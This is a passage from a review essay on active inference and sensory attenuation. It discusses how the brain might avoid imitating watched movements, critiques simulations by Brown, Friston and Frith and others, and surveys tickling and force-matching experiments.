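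Friston also discusses a study of walking in which people took movements to be their own even when an outside disturbance had made them change course without noticing. He takes this to show that reflexes can remove an error before the brain has to represent it. It may also show that the sense of having acted depends more on coarse information, such as having meant to walk, than on a close comparison of predicted and received sensations. Such information would be available early enough to set a gain.

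A single setting of reflex gain cannot work when the woman watches and acts at once. If the friend hands her the cup, she has to follow his arm while extending her own. Her reflex gain must then be high for her reach and almost zero for his, in the same muscles at the same time.

### Other ways to keep still

Separate models for self and other would prevent the problem from arising. *Seeing what you want to see* gives this idea some support. In that experiment, people's prior expectations about the results of their own actions were exaggerated. When they watched a computer act, the spread of their expectations closely matched the real spread of results, which they had learned from 50 practice trials and about 100 more. A single model with a single set of priors would not produce this difference. But a shared model could use different priors in different contexts, and people may not treat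 a computer as they would treat another person. Five participants seem to have formed no reliable expectations about the watched actions. Fully separate models would also be less efficient than a shared one, since the observer would have to learn twice how arms move.

A label for identity costs much less. The model keeps one body of knowledge about reaching and adds a variable for who is doing it, so that a reach by the friend predicts the sight of his arm moving and the feeling of her own at rest. Let $q$ be the probability her brain gives to the hypothesis that she is the one reaching. The expected position of her own arm is then

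$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$$

With the label, a small error causes only a small movement. If her brain puts the probability $q$ that she is the mover at 2 per cent, her arm rises 2 per cent of the way and stops, even at full reflex gain. A 2 per cent leak in the gain, however, would eventually let the arm rise all the way. The label can still fail if her brain counts the slight rise as evidence that she is reaching, because $q$ would then increase and the arm would rise further. The label also changes the original claim that watching generates all the predictions of acting. She may still work out how the reach feels to her friend, but her brain does not compare that feeling with the signals from her own spindles.

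Differences in viewpoint and posture are a less promising answer. She sees his arm from across the table, and it starts from a different position from hers. According to *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, the firing rate of mirror neurons varies with the angle of view. This gives the brain good evidence about whose arm is moving, so it could help to set a label, but it doesn't stop a proprioceptive prediction from reaching the spinal cord. A difference in posture could even make her muscles contract harder, because if his arm starts higher than hers, the predicted position is further from her arm's sensed position and the error is larger. The answer also fails when the views coincide, as when someone watches film from a camera on another person's head.

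The remaining possibility is that the prediction does prepare the observer to imitate, but her brain inhibits the movement. People do show traces of a tendency to imitate. According to *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?*, a well-replicated finding is that they start an action faster while watching someone perform a similar action than while watching a dissimilar one. The brain evidently does not fully separate self from other. This is consistent with the gain account, because participants in these tasks have to act while they watch, so their reflex gain must be high enough to let them respond. Other theories also predict the effect, including the older idea that the brain matches seen movements directly to its own.

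The tendency to imitate also depends on the situation. *Simulating My Own or Others Action Plans?* cites an experiment by van Schie and colleagues in which people started identical actions faster when the context called for imitation, and different actions faster when it called for complementary ones. The paper takes this as a sign that people can inhibit imitation. Its own participants showed no imitation effect, although other studies with a live partner had found involuntary imitation.

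Learned associations could also explain this flexibility. *Reaction Time “Mismatch Costs” Change with the Likelihood of Stimulus–Response Compatibility* attributes mirroring to associations between seeing an action and performing it. People usually see and perform the same action together, as when they watch their own hands, so most of these associations link matching actions. Training people to respond with a different action can shrink or reverse the advantage for matching actions. Inhibition alone would explain a smaller advantage, but a reversal suggests that seeing one action now prepares another. Active inference can also account for this if the generative model learns that her own next movement tends to differ from the one she sees. The model must then represent her movement and his separately, which a shared prediction does not do.

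Reducing the reflex gain would not stop other people's speech from affecting how a listener later speaks. In active inference, she revises her auditory predictions while hearing others and later uses those same predictions to speak. *Active inference and speech motor control* offers this as an explanation of why speakers continue to be influenced by the voices around them throughout life. Because the influence comes through learning, it doesn't require her muscles to respond while she listens.

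Something similar may happen with limbs. *Prediction error induced motor contagions in human behaviors* reports two experiments on motor contagion, an unintended change in a person's actions after watching someone else's. Usually the observer's actions become more like the ones they watched. When the watched actions differed from what observers expected, a distinct form of contagion appeared, which did not necessarily make their actions more similar. If predicting a movement partly activated the muscles that produce it, the observers' actions should always have become more similar. The result fits better with the idea that prediction errors change observers' models of their own movements, though other explanations remain possible.

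### Forecasts and intentions

A broader objection is that active inference describes both forecasting that an arm will rise and intending to raise it as predictions, although they seem to be different states. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press raised this objection in 2020. *Active inference and speech motor control*, of which Press is also an author, explains it in terms of precision. Giving a prediction more weight means giving the sensory evidence less, so one prediction can act as a belief that evidence revises or as a desire that the body fulfils, but not as both at once. Yet people often believe that one thing will happen while wanting another. The review quotes the view being criticised, that desired outcomes are "simply those that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain".

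A defender of active inference can reply that a forecast and an intention differ only in their precision, meaning the weight the brain gives them, and in which sense they concern. A woman may forecast that her friend will knock over his cup while hoping that he won't. Her forecast is about what she will see, and her brain gives little weight to any proprioceptive part of it. An intention to lift her own arm is a heavily weighted prediction about her own muscles.

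This works fairly well for other people's movements, but much less well for predictions about one's own body. Suppose a physiotherapist has lifted the woman's arm ten times on the count of three, has asked her to keep it limp, and is about to lift it again. She confidently expects to feel her forearm rise. Her prediction involves the same limb and the same sense as an intention to lift it would, and it is at least as likely to come true. Yet she does not intend to lift her arm and can leave her muscles slack.

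A defender of active inference could say that the observer's brain gives the forecast low precision at the spinal cord. But precision is supposed to reflect how reliable the brain assumes a prediction to be, and this forecast is very reliable. If the brain can give it a low weight anyway, the weight determines which predictions the body carries out rather than measuring confidence, and that is what the critics mean by an intention.

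A person with a tremor presents the opposite difficulty, because she expects her hand to shake but intends to hold it steady. If the expectation and the intention are both predictions about the same muscles, combining them according to their precision makes her hand shake somewhat less, which is neither what she expects nor what she intends.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer answered the objection by putting beliefs and desires at different levels of a model of decision making. According to *Active inference and speech motor control*, the error at the lower level is the difference between the expected state and the current one, and it is used to revise beliefs. The error at the higher level is the difference between the outcome expected from an action and the desired outcome, and it drives the intention to act. The person with a tremor can then expect a shaking hand at the lower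 level and want a steady one at the higher level, without averaging the two. The review notes that this resembles FACTS, a model of speech that separates the desired shape of the vocal tract from the estimated positions of the tongue and lips.

The reply works by giving the brain two quantities where the simple account had one. Both can be probability distributions, so the mathematics can stay uniform. But an intention is then a precise prediction that also has a particular place in the model, where a mismatch leads to action instead of only revising the prediction.

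The mixed models that Limanowski and colleagues describe allow such a division. An upper layer works in discrete steps and evaluates alternative goals and sequences of actions, including ones the person never performs. A lower layer works continuously and guides the muscles. Such a model could represent the woman's reach or her friend's without sending the matching prediction to her spinal cord. Some mechanism would have to select which reach to pass to the lower layer and exclude her friend's.

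Tapping her biceps tendon while she watches him reach could help distinguish these designs. If her brain prevents imitation by reducing the reflex gain almost to zero, the tap should produce hardly any contraction. If her brain instead withholds the prediction of his reach from her spinal cord, the reflex should be about as strong as at rest.

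## Computer simulations and robots built on the theory

A modeller can set the reflex gain and ascending gain of a simulated body at will, which nobody can do in a person, and see whether the body moves. A working simulation shows that the parts of the theory fit together, but not that the brain uses them. It is also weaker evidence when the modeller has built more of the result into it.

### A push from inside or outside

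The simulated subject in Brown and colleagues' model produces one force and has two senses, proprioception and touch. Its own push affects both, while a push from outside affects only touch. For example, if both senses signal 2, the subject is pushing, but if touch signals 2 and proprioception signals nothing, the push comes from outside.

The simulated subject's generative model contains an internal and an external cause from the start, but no information about muscles or reflexes. The subject only attributes some sensations to a cause that an observer would call the self. Because the simulation assumes the distinction between self and outside, it can't explain how a brain acquires it. It also doesn't explain how the brain knows who is about to move, because the modellers supply the belief that the internal cause will rise.

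The parameter $\gamma$ controls precision attenuation, which is how far sensory precision falls as the believed self-made force rises. The scale is logarithmic, so each unit changes the precision by a factor of about 2.7. During a strong push, a $\gamma$ of 6 can cut sensory precision to about a four-hundredth, while a $\gamma$ of 2 cuts it only to about a seventh. At 0 the precision stays constant, and below 0 sensation becomes more precise during a push. Attenuation reinforces itself, since believing in a push lowers sensory precision, which allows the belief to grow.

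Brown and colleagues started a movement by giving the simulated subject a prior belief that the internal cause would rise briefly to 1 and fall again. With $\gamma$ at 6, the subject pushed, and both senses registered the push almost exactly as predicted. Its uncertainty about the force increased while the push lasted. With $\gamma$ at 2, the movement was what they call "profoundly suppressed", and the subject was confident that nothing was happening.

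They then lowered $\gamma$ step by step from 6 to -4, and the push gradually shrank. But in describing this sweep, they say the movement was around half its maximum size at a $\gamma$ of 2. Their first description also gives sensory precision as higher than the precision of the prior belief at that setting, while their second gives the two as equal. Equal precisions would put the belief halfway in the one-joint example, which fits a half-size movement.

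Both descriptions imply that less attenuation means less movement. The size of the reduction matters for the interpretation because Brown and colleagues compare the result at 2 with an inability to move, but a subject that pushes half as hard as intended can still move.

The sweep also kept the brief intention and the decaying force, so it shows that attenuation matters a great deal under those conditions but doesn't show that every movement needs it.

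Brown and colleagues compare the simulation to choking, in which athletes fail at a practised movement when they think about it. Attending to it would raise sensory precision and so hold the movement back. The comparison is loose, because the simulated push only gets smaller, whereas an athlete who chokes usually still moves, but badly.

### Matching a force

The same simulated subject reproduces the force-matching illusion, people's tendency to press too hard on themselves when they match an outside force. This result follows from the assumption that people report the lower edge of the 90 per cent confidence interval for a force. Precision attenuation lowers that edge for the subject's own force.

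To simulate the matching, Brown and colleagues set the outside force equal to this lower edge. They repeated this with intended pushes from half to twice the usual size. The subject's own force exceeded the matched force every time, and the results closely resembled human data.

However, in the simulation, the modellers do the matching instead of the subject. The simulated subject pushes first, and the modellers then calculate the outside force that counts as a match. In the human task, a machine presses first and the person then chooses how hard to press.

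Their calculation also compares how strong the subject's push feels with how strong the outside force actually is. But if people report the lower edge for every force, the outside force should feel weaker than it is too. In the earlier example, a self-made force of 2 newtons, give or take 0.8, feels like 1.2, so the simulated procedure would match it with an outside force of 1.2 newtons. If the uncertainty about the outside force is 0.2, however, that 1.2-newton force would feel like 1.0, and a true match would need 1.4 newtons. The illusion would then shrink from 0.8 to 0.6 newtons.

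The size of the illusion also depends on the choice of the 90 per cent bound. A subject that reported the middle of the interval would show almost no illusion, and one that reported the 99 per cent bound would show a larger one. Since the modellers could adjust both the bound and $\gamma$, a close fit to human data is weak evidence for the mechanism. A better test would measure each person's uncertainty separately and use it to predict the size of that person's illusion.

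### An opponent who is not there

In the simulation with an imaginary outside force, Brown and colleagues reduced sensory attenuation and raised the precision at the higher levels of the model by four log units, a factor of about 55. The simulated subject could move again, and its force matching became nearly accurate, which they compare with results from people with schizophrenia. But whenever it pressed a finger on its hand, it inferred that something was also pushing the hand against the finger.

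The subject still estimated the forces accurately, but at the next level up it inferred the wrong cause for them. Brown and colleagues call a false inference at the lower level an illusion and one at the higher level a delusion.

The imaginary force opposes the push because the sensed force is weaker than predicted, and an outside force is the only other cause in the model. If the model also included a tired muscle, that might account for the shortfall instead. The simulation shows how overly precise signals can lead to a false belief about what causes a sensation, but the content of that belief depends partly on which causes the model includes.

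### One model for writing and watching

The handwriting simulation tests the idea that the brain uses the same model for acting and watching. A high-level part of the model runs through a sequence of states, each active for a while before the next takes over. The sequence specifies a series of points that pull the hand along.

When the model in *The phantastic organ* watches, it has only vision available, yet the same high-level states become active.

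In the equations, removing a signal has the same effect as giving its errors a weight of zero. The modellers' shortcut is therefore mathematically valid, but it avoids the problem of leakage, which arises at any weight above zero.

The overlap between writing and watching was also built into the model, which had only one set of high-level states to use for both. The informative result is that vision could activate those states correctly without any signals from the arm. The modellers also made the watched movement violate the model's expectations and calculated the electrical brain responses that should follow, which experimenters can look for.

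*An active inference model of hierarchical action understanding, learning and imitation* (Proietti, Pezzulo and Tessari, 2023) extends the approach to learning. In four simulations, a tennis learner watches a teacher's shots and builds a repertoire of actions that it uses for both understanding and imitation. The learner has to store a shot without performing it immediately, so that it can choose when to imitate it.

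### Birds that sing and listen in turn

The handwriting model wrote in one condition and watched in another, whereas the two birds that Friston and Frith (2015) simulated in *A Duet for one* alternate between singing and listening. In each bird, a process that unfolds over seconds steers one about ten times faster, which controls the song's pitch and loudness. Both processes are chaotic, so two birds that start in slightly different states soon sing quite different songs.

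In Friston and Frith's model, the simulated birds use the same processes to recognise a song as to sing one, and only the precision settings differ. When the modellers cut off the last chirps of a familiar song, the listening bird briefly perceived a chirp that wasn't there, at the right time but at too low a pitch.

| Activity | Log precision of proprioceptive errors | Log precision of auditory errors | Result |
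|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | -8 | 2 | The bird recognises the song and stays silent |
| Singing, hearing not attenuated | 8 | 2 | The song is faint, high-pitched and unrecognisable |
| Singing, hearing attenuated | 8 | 0 | The song is well formed |

The reflex gain rises by 16 log units between listening and singing, a factor of nearly nine million. If the singing gain is just enough to complete a movement in one cycle, the listening gain would produce about one nine-millionth of the movement per cycle, far below the 0.02 per cent that kept the observer's arm almost still. That is easily low enough to keep the simulated birds silent, but a real reflex is unlikely to have such a wide range of gain.

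The precision of hearing changes much less, by a factor of about 7. The bird needs this change because its reflexes take a moment to act, so it hears its own song slightly later than its generative model predicts. When hearing is precise, the bird keeps trying to correct errors caused only by the delay, and these corrections ruin the song. People have a similar problem when they hear their own voice with a delay.

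The bird starts singing without trouble, but the song then goes wrong, which is a different problem from the one Brown and colleagues simulated. Friston and Frith acknowledge that they could have included the delay in the generative model instead, but they chose attenuation as the simpler solution. In this simulation, attenuation makes up for an inaccurate model of the body, and an accurate model might not need it.

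Friston and Frith also left out the proprioceptive error that would travel up to the brain. Without it, no signal from the vocal muscles can contradict the bird's intention to sing, so the original conflict between intention and evidence disappears. They accept that the descending predictions then become motor commands, and that the accompanying predictions of sound become "corollary discharge", the usual term for signals that carry a command's expected effects to the senses. A defender of the forward-model account could adopt this simulation almost unchanged.

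In the duet, the two birds took turns, one singing for two seconds while the other listened. Their songs diverged when the birds were too far apart to hear each other, but synchronised almost immediately when they were within earshot. By the end of the first turn, the listener's internal states matched the singer's, so it could continue the song from where the other had stopped rather than just repeat what it had heard.

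Friston and Frith offer the birds' duet as a mathematical picture of simple communication. It shows that systems that predict each other can synchronise, though the synchrony depends on giving both birds the same generative model. Synchrony is not evidence that two systems are predicting each other, because it also occurs in systems that make no predictions, such as the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw fall into step in the seventeenth century. Those clocks, which Friston and Frith compare with the birds, influenced each other through the beam they hung from.

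The modellers also decided when each bird sang. The birds' internal states represent the song but not the singer, and only the precision settings differ between the bird that sings and the one that listens. Friston and Frith say a fuller model would need beliefs about when to listen and when to talk, which they did not include. The simulation therefore does not address how a brain chooses the right settings before anyone has moved. The birds also never sing together, which would require high reflex gain and close attention to another's song at the same time.

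### Telling one's own writing from another's

Another model of handwriting prevents unwanted imitation without reducing precision. Its designers trained it on ten examples of each digit from 0 to 9, all written by one person on a tablet. The top level groups similar ways of writing a digit, the middle level stores sequences of strokes, and the bottom level handles vision and movement. A simulated spring pulls the pen towards each target point in turn.

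Without restraint, a model of this kind performs whatever action it strongly predicts, much as people with echopraxia copy what they see. The designers therefore added a gate, which is opened by an intention signal from outside the model. The signal selects one digit, raises its probability throughout the hierarchy, and allows the bottom level to write it. When the model is only observing, there is no signal and the gate stays closed. This supports the claim that a shared model needs some way to prevent imitation, but the mechanism is closer to withholding a prediction than to reducing reflex gain. The designers concede that the signal looks artificial and suggest that higher levels of a larger model could supply it.

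While writing, the model compares the shape and timing of the strokes it sees with those it predicted, and builds up a score for how likely it is to have produced the strokes it sees. When it saw its own writing, the score rose quickly to a high level. In another run, it wrote a 1 while the designers showed it someone writing a 3. The score rose a little at first, probably because the two digits begin in similar ways, but ended at about 0.2.

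Because the model is deterministic, repeating a run gives the same result, so the two runs don't measure how reliable the score is. The designers examined the score only while the model was writing, so the runs show that it can detect a mismatch between what it writes and what it sees, but not that it can recognise another person's writing. If another writer produced the same digit at the same pace, the score would presumably be high and the model would classify the writing as its own.

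Signals from the muscles would help in that case, but the designers withheld them from the level that computes the score because they wanted to see how well it could work with vision alone. The result suggests that a brain could use timing and shape as evidence of who acted, but this evidence is available only after the movement has begun, which is too late to help decide whether to open the gate.

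### Attenuation that a network learns

Brown and colleagues wrote precision attenuation into their model, and Friston and Frith set it by hand. *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (Idei, Ohata and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether a neural network could develop it through learning.

A recurrent network, whose activity depends partly on its own earlier activity, was trained to predict three joint angles of a simulated robot and the position of a red object. In each five-second cycle, the robot moved at random and then returned to a fixed posture. The object moved with the robot's hand in 24 training sequences and independently of it in another 24. The robot's own movements were the same in both sets, so any difference in the network's responses must come from the relation between hand and object, not from movement itself. This separates sensory attenuation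 from sensory gating.

One sensory area of the network handles the joint angles and another the object. An association area connects them, and an executive area above it represents the overall situation. Training reduced free energy, which here is the prediction error plus a small penalty when an area's estimate departs from its prior expectation. Each area learned how precise its expectations should be in each situation.

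After training, the sensory areas responded less when the robot moved the object itself. Idei and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and tested each eight times. The average difference was about 1.1 times its standard deviation across the networks, with a p-value of 0.008. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular starting point, though it could still depend on the design all ten networks shared.

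The order in which the effect developed helps to explain it. The sensory areas first became more responsive as the networks learned to reproduce the sequences, and their responses then declined when the robot moved the object itself. When the robot moves the object, one cause explains both the joint angles and the object's position, so the association area can represent them together, leaving little for the sensory areas to represent. When the object moves independently, each sensory area has to track a separate cause. In a test where the object stopped following the hand halfway through, the executive area's state changed abruptly and the sensory areas became more responsive.

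Brown and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, in which the subject gives sensory evidence less precision during a push and becomes less certain of the force. In Idei and colleagues' network, the sensory areas' expectations become very precise, so errors barely change them, and the association area makes most of the adjustments. If people report the lower edge of a confidence interval, greater certainty in the sensory areas should make a self-made sensation feel stronger. Idei and colleagues measured the size of the network's internal responses, so their result needs a different explanation of why the sensation feels faint.

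The network also doesn't need attenuation to move the robot, which moves in both situations, including the one in which its sensory areas respond strongly. The network passes its predicted joint angles to a PID controller, a standard engineering device that drives each joint towards a target angle. Idei and colleagues regard this as active inference, because the controller makes the predictions come true. But the network doesn't have to discount the evidence about where the joints are before the controller can correct their angles. In effect, reflex gain and ascending gain are separate, so the robot can act by predicting even when sensory attenuation is weak.

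Reducing free energy did not always produce sensory attenuation. When Idei and colleagues weakened the penalty in the sensory areas of their networks, attenuation failed to develop properly, although free energy on the training data was lower than in the original networks. Weakening the penalty would tend to lower free energy anyway, because the penalty is part of it, but the prediction error fell too. Attenuation also weakened when they removed units from the association or executive area. It seems to depend on whether the network represents hand and object as having a common cause, and not just on how well it predicts them.

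The modellers provided conditions that favour attenuation, although they did not program it. The network had separate sensory areas, a shared area above them, and training data with only two clearly different situations. A child would have to discover such situations in much messier experience, where objects follow the hand only some of the time.

### From simulated bodies to physical robots

Idei and colleagues got their training movements by having people move a physical robot by hand, but they describe the experiment itself as a robotic simulation. Brown and colleagues discuss earlier work in which Yamashita and Tani used a hierarchical predictive coding network to control a humanoid robot. Adding noise to the connections from higher to lower levels made the robot's movements disorganised or repetitive, or stopped them.

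This disturbance weakened the predictions, whereas a low $\gamma$ in the simulated subject left the sensory evidence too strong. Either can stop movement, because movement in the simple model depends on the ratio between the two precisions. A robot's failure to move is therefore not enough to identify which precision is wrong.

A physical robot could test the theory in ways that these simulations do not, because friction, limb weight and motor delays would impede its movements even if the modeller had not thought of them. The garbled birdsong suggests that attenuation could help most when the body and the generative model differ in this way.

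A robot reaching its target would not be enough to support the theory, because ordinary industrial controllers also drive joints towards target angles. A more useful experiment would give one robot the same targets under three conditions: sensory precision that falls during movement, constant sensory precision, and a conventional controller. If the robot moved as quickly and accurately with constant precision as with falling precision, even under load and with delayed feedback, then a machine that acts by predicting would not need sensory attenuation to move.

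## Behavioural experiments on self-produced touch and sound

Experimenters study sensory attenuation by giving people the same touch from their own hand and from a machine, and asking how strong each feels. Active inference and the forward-model account both predict that the self-made touch will feel weaker, so an experiment to distinguish them must also vary something else, such as when the touch arrives, whether the person expects it, or which limb is moving.

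### Tickling by rod and by robot

People can't tickle themselves, and knowing what is coming doesn't explain why, since most children are ticklish even when they know exactly where and when the tickling will happen. In *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation*, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1998) examined how a person's own movement affects the brain's response to touch. They scanned the brains of six volunteers while a piece of soft foam on a pivoting rod touched the left palm about twice a second. Either the volunteer moved the rod with the right hand or the experimenter moved it from outside the scanner. In two further conditions, the foam didn't touch the palm while the volunteer either moved the rod or lay still.

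The secondary somatosensory cortex, which helps process touch, was less active when the volunteers produced the touch than when the experimenter did. Part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, was less active during movements that produced a touch than during the same movements without one. Blakemore and colleagues concluded that the cerebellum predicts the touch and supplies the signal that cancels it.

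While the volunteers moved the rod, the somatosensory areas of the cortex were equally active whether or not the foam touched the palm. This could happen if movement suppressed touch in general, without any specific prediction. The case for a specific prediction therefore depends on the cerebellar results from six people.

Experiments that vary the timing of the touch provide better evidence. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999), participants moved one robot with the left hand, and a second robot reproduced the movement as a stroke on the right palm. They rated these strokes as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than strokes that a robot made by itself. The strokes felt progressively more tickly as the second robot's lag behind the first grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds. They also felt more tickly when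 the second robot changed the direction of the stroke.

The lag didn't change the left hand's movement or the stroke on the right palm, so a general loss of sensitivity during movement can't explain the ratings. Precision attenuation can't explain them either if it applies equally to everything a person feels while moving. It would have to depend on the predicted timing and direction of the touch.

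People can also relearn when to expect a self-produced touch. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* (Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson, 2019), participants repeatedly experienced the same delay between a movement and the touch it caused. They began to attenuate the delayed touch and attenuated an immediate touch less than before. Both changes depended on the number of delayed trials. Nothing suggests that the participants then found it harder to start a movement, as they should have if starting one requires attenuating the immediate touch.

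Other tickling experiments suggest that attenuation depends less on exact prediction. George Van Doorn, Jakob Hohwy and Mark Symmons (2014) gave people the illusion of having swapped bodies with someone else. The unfamiliar viewpoint should make sensations harder to predict, yet self-made strokes still tickled less than strokes from another person. A year later, Van Doorn, Hohwy and colleagues found that self-tickling remained weak even when they disturbed the path of the stroke. This fits active inference, in which attenuation comes with acting and does not depend on a close match between predicted and received sensations. The apparent conflict with the 1999 result for changed direction may be only partial, because a mismatch can make a self-made stroke more ticklish than usual and still leave it less ticklish than another person's.

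### Why the force escalates

Forces in newtons are easier to compare between people than ratings of ticklishness. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) began with how children's fights escalate, with each child insisting that the other hit harder. They tested six pairs of people. A motor pressed one person's left index finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The two people then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. Each was told to use the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

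The force increased significantly in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent per turn and 3.2 newtons over eight turns. At 38 per cent a turn, a force grows about thirteenfold in eight turns, although both people are trying to keep it the same.

However, no participant in this experiment touched their own body. Each person felt the force they received in a resting finger, but judged the force they applied partly from the finger that was pressing. Sensory gating in the pressing finger could therefore cause the escalation without any specific prediction.

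The second experiment avoided this problem by measuring both forces on the same resting finger. A motor pressed the left index finger of twelve other people with between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons. They then reproduced the force on that finger, either by pressing on it through a sensor with the right index finger or by moving a joystick that controlled the motor. They were fairly accurate with the joystick but used too much force when they pressed directly. For direct pressing, the line relating their force to the target had an intercept 0.53 newtons higher than for the joystick and was 49 per cent steeper. If the joystick matches had been exact, a person aiming for 1 newton would have pressed directly with about 2.

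In both conditions, the person moves their right hand, causes the force and could in principle predict it. Moving the hand and causing the force are therefore not enough to weaken the touch. Shergill and colleagues suggest that the brain doesn't use its usual predictions when a joystick and a motor come between the hand and the finger. Active inference needs a similar explanation for why precision falls when the person presses directly but not when they use the joystick.

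### Expected contact that never happens

Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, tested whether a self-made touch feels weak only because the brain labels it as self-made afterwards. Participants tapped with the right index finger on a sensor fixed just above the left index finger, and a motor immediately tapped the left finger. It felt like tapping one finger with the other through a solid object. A second tap of varying strength followed, and participants said which of the two was harder.

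On one trial in six, the experimenters secretly moved the sensor out of the way. The right finger hit nothing, but the motor still tapped the left finger at the usual moment. If the brain assigned causes afterwards, it would have had good evidence that the tap came from outside.

| Trial | Felt strength of the first tap, relative to its real strength |
|---|---|
| Right finger makes contact | 0.71 |
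| Right finger unexpectedly misses | 0.73 |
| Contact, but the tap comes half a second late | 0.95 |

The tap felt just as weak when the finger missed, so attenuation did not require the sensation of contact in the right finger. In a second group, the right finger never touched the sensor. These participants made the same movement and received a tap at the same point in it, but did not attenuate the tap. Each group had only ten people, though the difference between the groups was clear.

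The second group's result is hard to explain if attenuation simply accompanies movement. Its members moved normally, and the tap was entirely predictable from the movement, but they did not expect one finger to touch the other. Brown and colleagues could explain this, because in their simulation precision falls as the believed self-made force rises, and a finger that meets only air exerts no force. But their account must then assume that the brain has already worked out which sensations it is about to cause, which is most of what a forward model does.

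Attenuation can also begin before anything moves. In 2006, Martin Voss and colleagues used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to delay a voluntary finger movement. Stimuli to the finger felt weaker during the delay, while the finger was still at rest. They concluded that the signal responsible originates upstream of the primary motor cortex. This timing is necessary for active inference, in which a drop in sensory precision lets the movement start. It is also compatible with the forward-model account if the brain copies the command before the motor cortex sends it out.

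Some stimuli feel weaker even though they come too early for a copied command or a planned drop in precision to affect them. *Mere Expectation to Move Causes Attenuation of Sensory Signals* reports that people felt a stimulus as weaker even when it came 50 milliseconds before a cue told them which finger to move. The cue was random, so they could not have known which finger to prepare. Since they took about 325 milliseconds to respond, the movement affected the perception of a stimulus up to 375 milliseconds earlier. A stimulus 100 milliseconds before the cue did not feel weaker. The paper attributes the attenuation to backward masking, in which a later event interferes with the perception of an earlier one. In a second experiment, people could guess the cue and prepare for it, and here attenuation did seem to come from preparation. A touch that feels weaker near the start of a movement may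 therefore have more than one cause.

### Weaker, or less precise?

Most of these experiments measure touch on a still hand, whereas active inference requires the brain to discount evidence from the limb that is about to move. If a woman taps her left finger with her right, the signals that could prevent the movement come from her right arm, so she could start it while feeling the touch on her left finger at full strength.

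Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, measured how perception of a touch changes when people produce it themselves and when they move the touched limb. Each of the 24 participants compared two taps on the left index finger in every trial. A motor delivered the first tap, always at 2 newtons, either when the participant tapped a sensor with the right hand or without any action by the participant. During this tap, the left arm either rested or slid forward 25 centimetres. From the answers, they calculated how strong the first tap felt and how large a difference people needed to tell two taps apart. This difference is larger when perception is less precise.

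| Comparison | Felt strength | Smallest noticeable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-made against outside tap, left arm still | About 0.25 newtons weaker | No change found |
| Self-made against outside tap, left arm moving | About 0.27 newtons weaker | No change found |
| Left arm moving against still, outside tap | About 0.08 newtons weaker | About 0.06 newtons larger |

Producing the tap oneself mainly made it feel weaker, while moving the touched arm mainly reduced precision. The two effects did not interact, and people who showed a larger effect of one kind did not tend to show a larger effect of the other. When the left arm was still, the data were about four times as likely if self-touch had no effect on precision as if it had one.

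This result is a serious problem for Brown and colleagues, who explained the force-matching illusion by greater uncertainty, because the self-made tap felt weaker but people judged it as precisely as before. A defender can reply that the noticeable difference measures how much people's judgements scatter, while the theory concerns how reliable the brain takes a signal to be. The brain could underrate a good signal without people's judgements scattering more. In that case, the experiment doesn't contradict the theory, but it doesn't support it either.

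The loss of precision in the moving arm is much closer to what active inference requires. It may ease the objection that movement depends on a false belief about precision, because if signals from a moving limb become less informative, the brain is right to give them less weight. Sensory gating, which Brown and colleagues used to argue against the forward model, fits precision attenuation better than the weakness of self-touch does, so the theory's proponents may have chosen the wrong phenomenon as evidence.

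It fits imperfectly, though, because the experiment measured touch during a movement, not the sense of the joint's position at the start of one. Kilteni and Ehrsson had expected the loss for a simpler reason, that a moving arm sends many other signals that make a tap harder to judge. That interference would occur even if the brain had turned nothing down. Gating is also not wholly independent of prediction. *Phantom touch illusion, an unexpected phenomenological effect of tactile gating* cites an experiment by Fuehrer and colleagues in which people lost sensitivity to both predictable and unpredictable touch patterns, but lost more to the predictable one.

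### Division and extra variability

In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) modelled each step of the force-matching task and fitted the model to the full spread of people's responses, which contains more information than the average error. Their main data set came from 121 people, 93 of them new. A motor pressed the left index finger with one of six forces between 1 and 3.5 newtons. Participants then had three seconds to reproduce the force, either directly, by pressing with the right index finger on a sensor that passed the force on, or indirectly, by moving a slider that controlled the motor.

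Even with the slider, people tended to make weak forces too strong and strong forces too weak, as if their memory of each force had drifted towards the average of the earlier ones. Because this error affects both conditions, Valè and colleagues measured attenuation by comparing each person's direct and slider matches for the same target. In two earlier studies without a slider or joystick condition, people exceeded the target by a mostly fixed amount, and the researchers concluded that the brain subtracts a constant from a self-made force.

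If the brain divides instead, it reduces the felt force by a factor $K$, and a person has to press $K$ times as hard to compensate:

$$F_{\text{direct}} = K \times F_{\text{slider}}$$

In the main data set, $K$ averaged 1.61, so a self-made force felt about 38 per cent weaker than the same force from the slider. Someone who produced 1 newton with the slider would press with 1.61 newtons directly, and someone who produced 3 would press with 4.83. If the brain subtracted a constant, the gap between slider and direct force would be the same at both levels. The division model fitted better in every group of healthy people that Valè and colleagues examined, including three age groups from another study.

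They had also predicted that direct matches would vary more from trial to trial. A prediction made from a copy of a motor command contains noise of its own, so the attenuation should be stronger on some trials than on others. For a slider force with average $F$ and standard deviation $\sigma_F$, and a factor with average $K$ and standard deviation $\sigma_K$, the standard deviation of the direct force is

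$$\sigma_{\text{direct}} = \sqrt{F^2\sigma_K^2 + (K^2+\sigma_K^2)\,\sigma_F^2}$$

Suppose a person's slider matches average 2 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Multiplying every match by exactly 1.61 would give a standard deviation of 0.48. In the main data set, the factor itself had a standard deviation of about 0.15, which raises the standard deviation of the result to 0.57. This variation also produces an occasional very hard press, because a high factor multiplies a force that may already be high, and the real responses had this long tail of hard presses.

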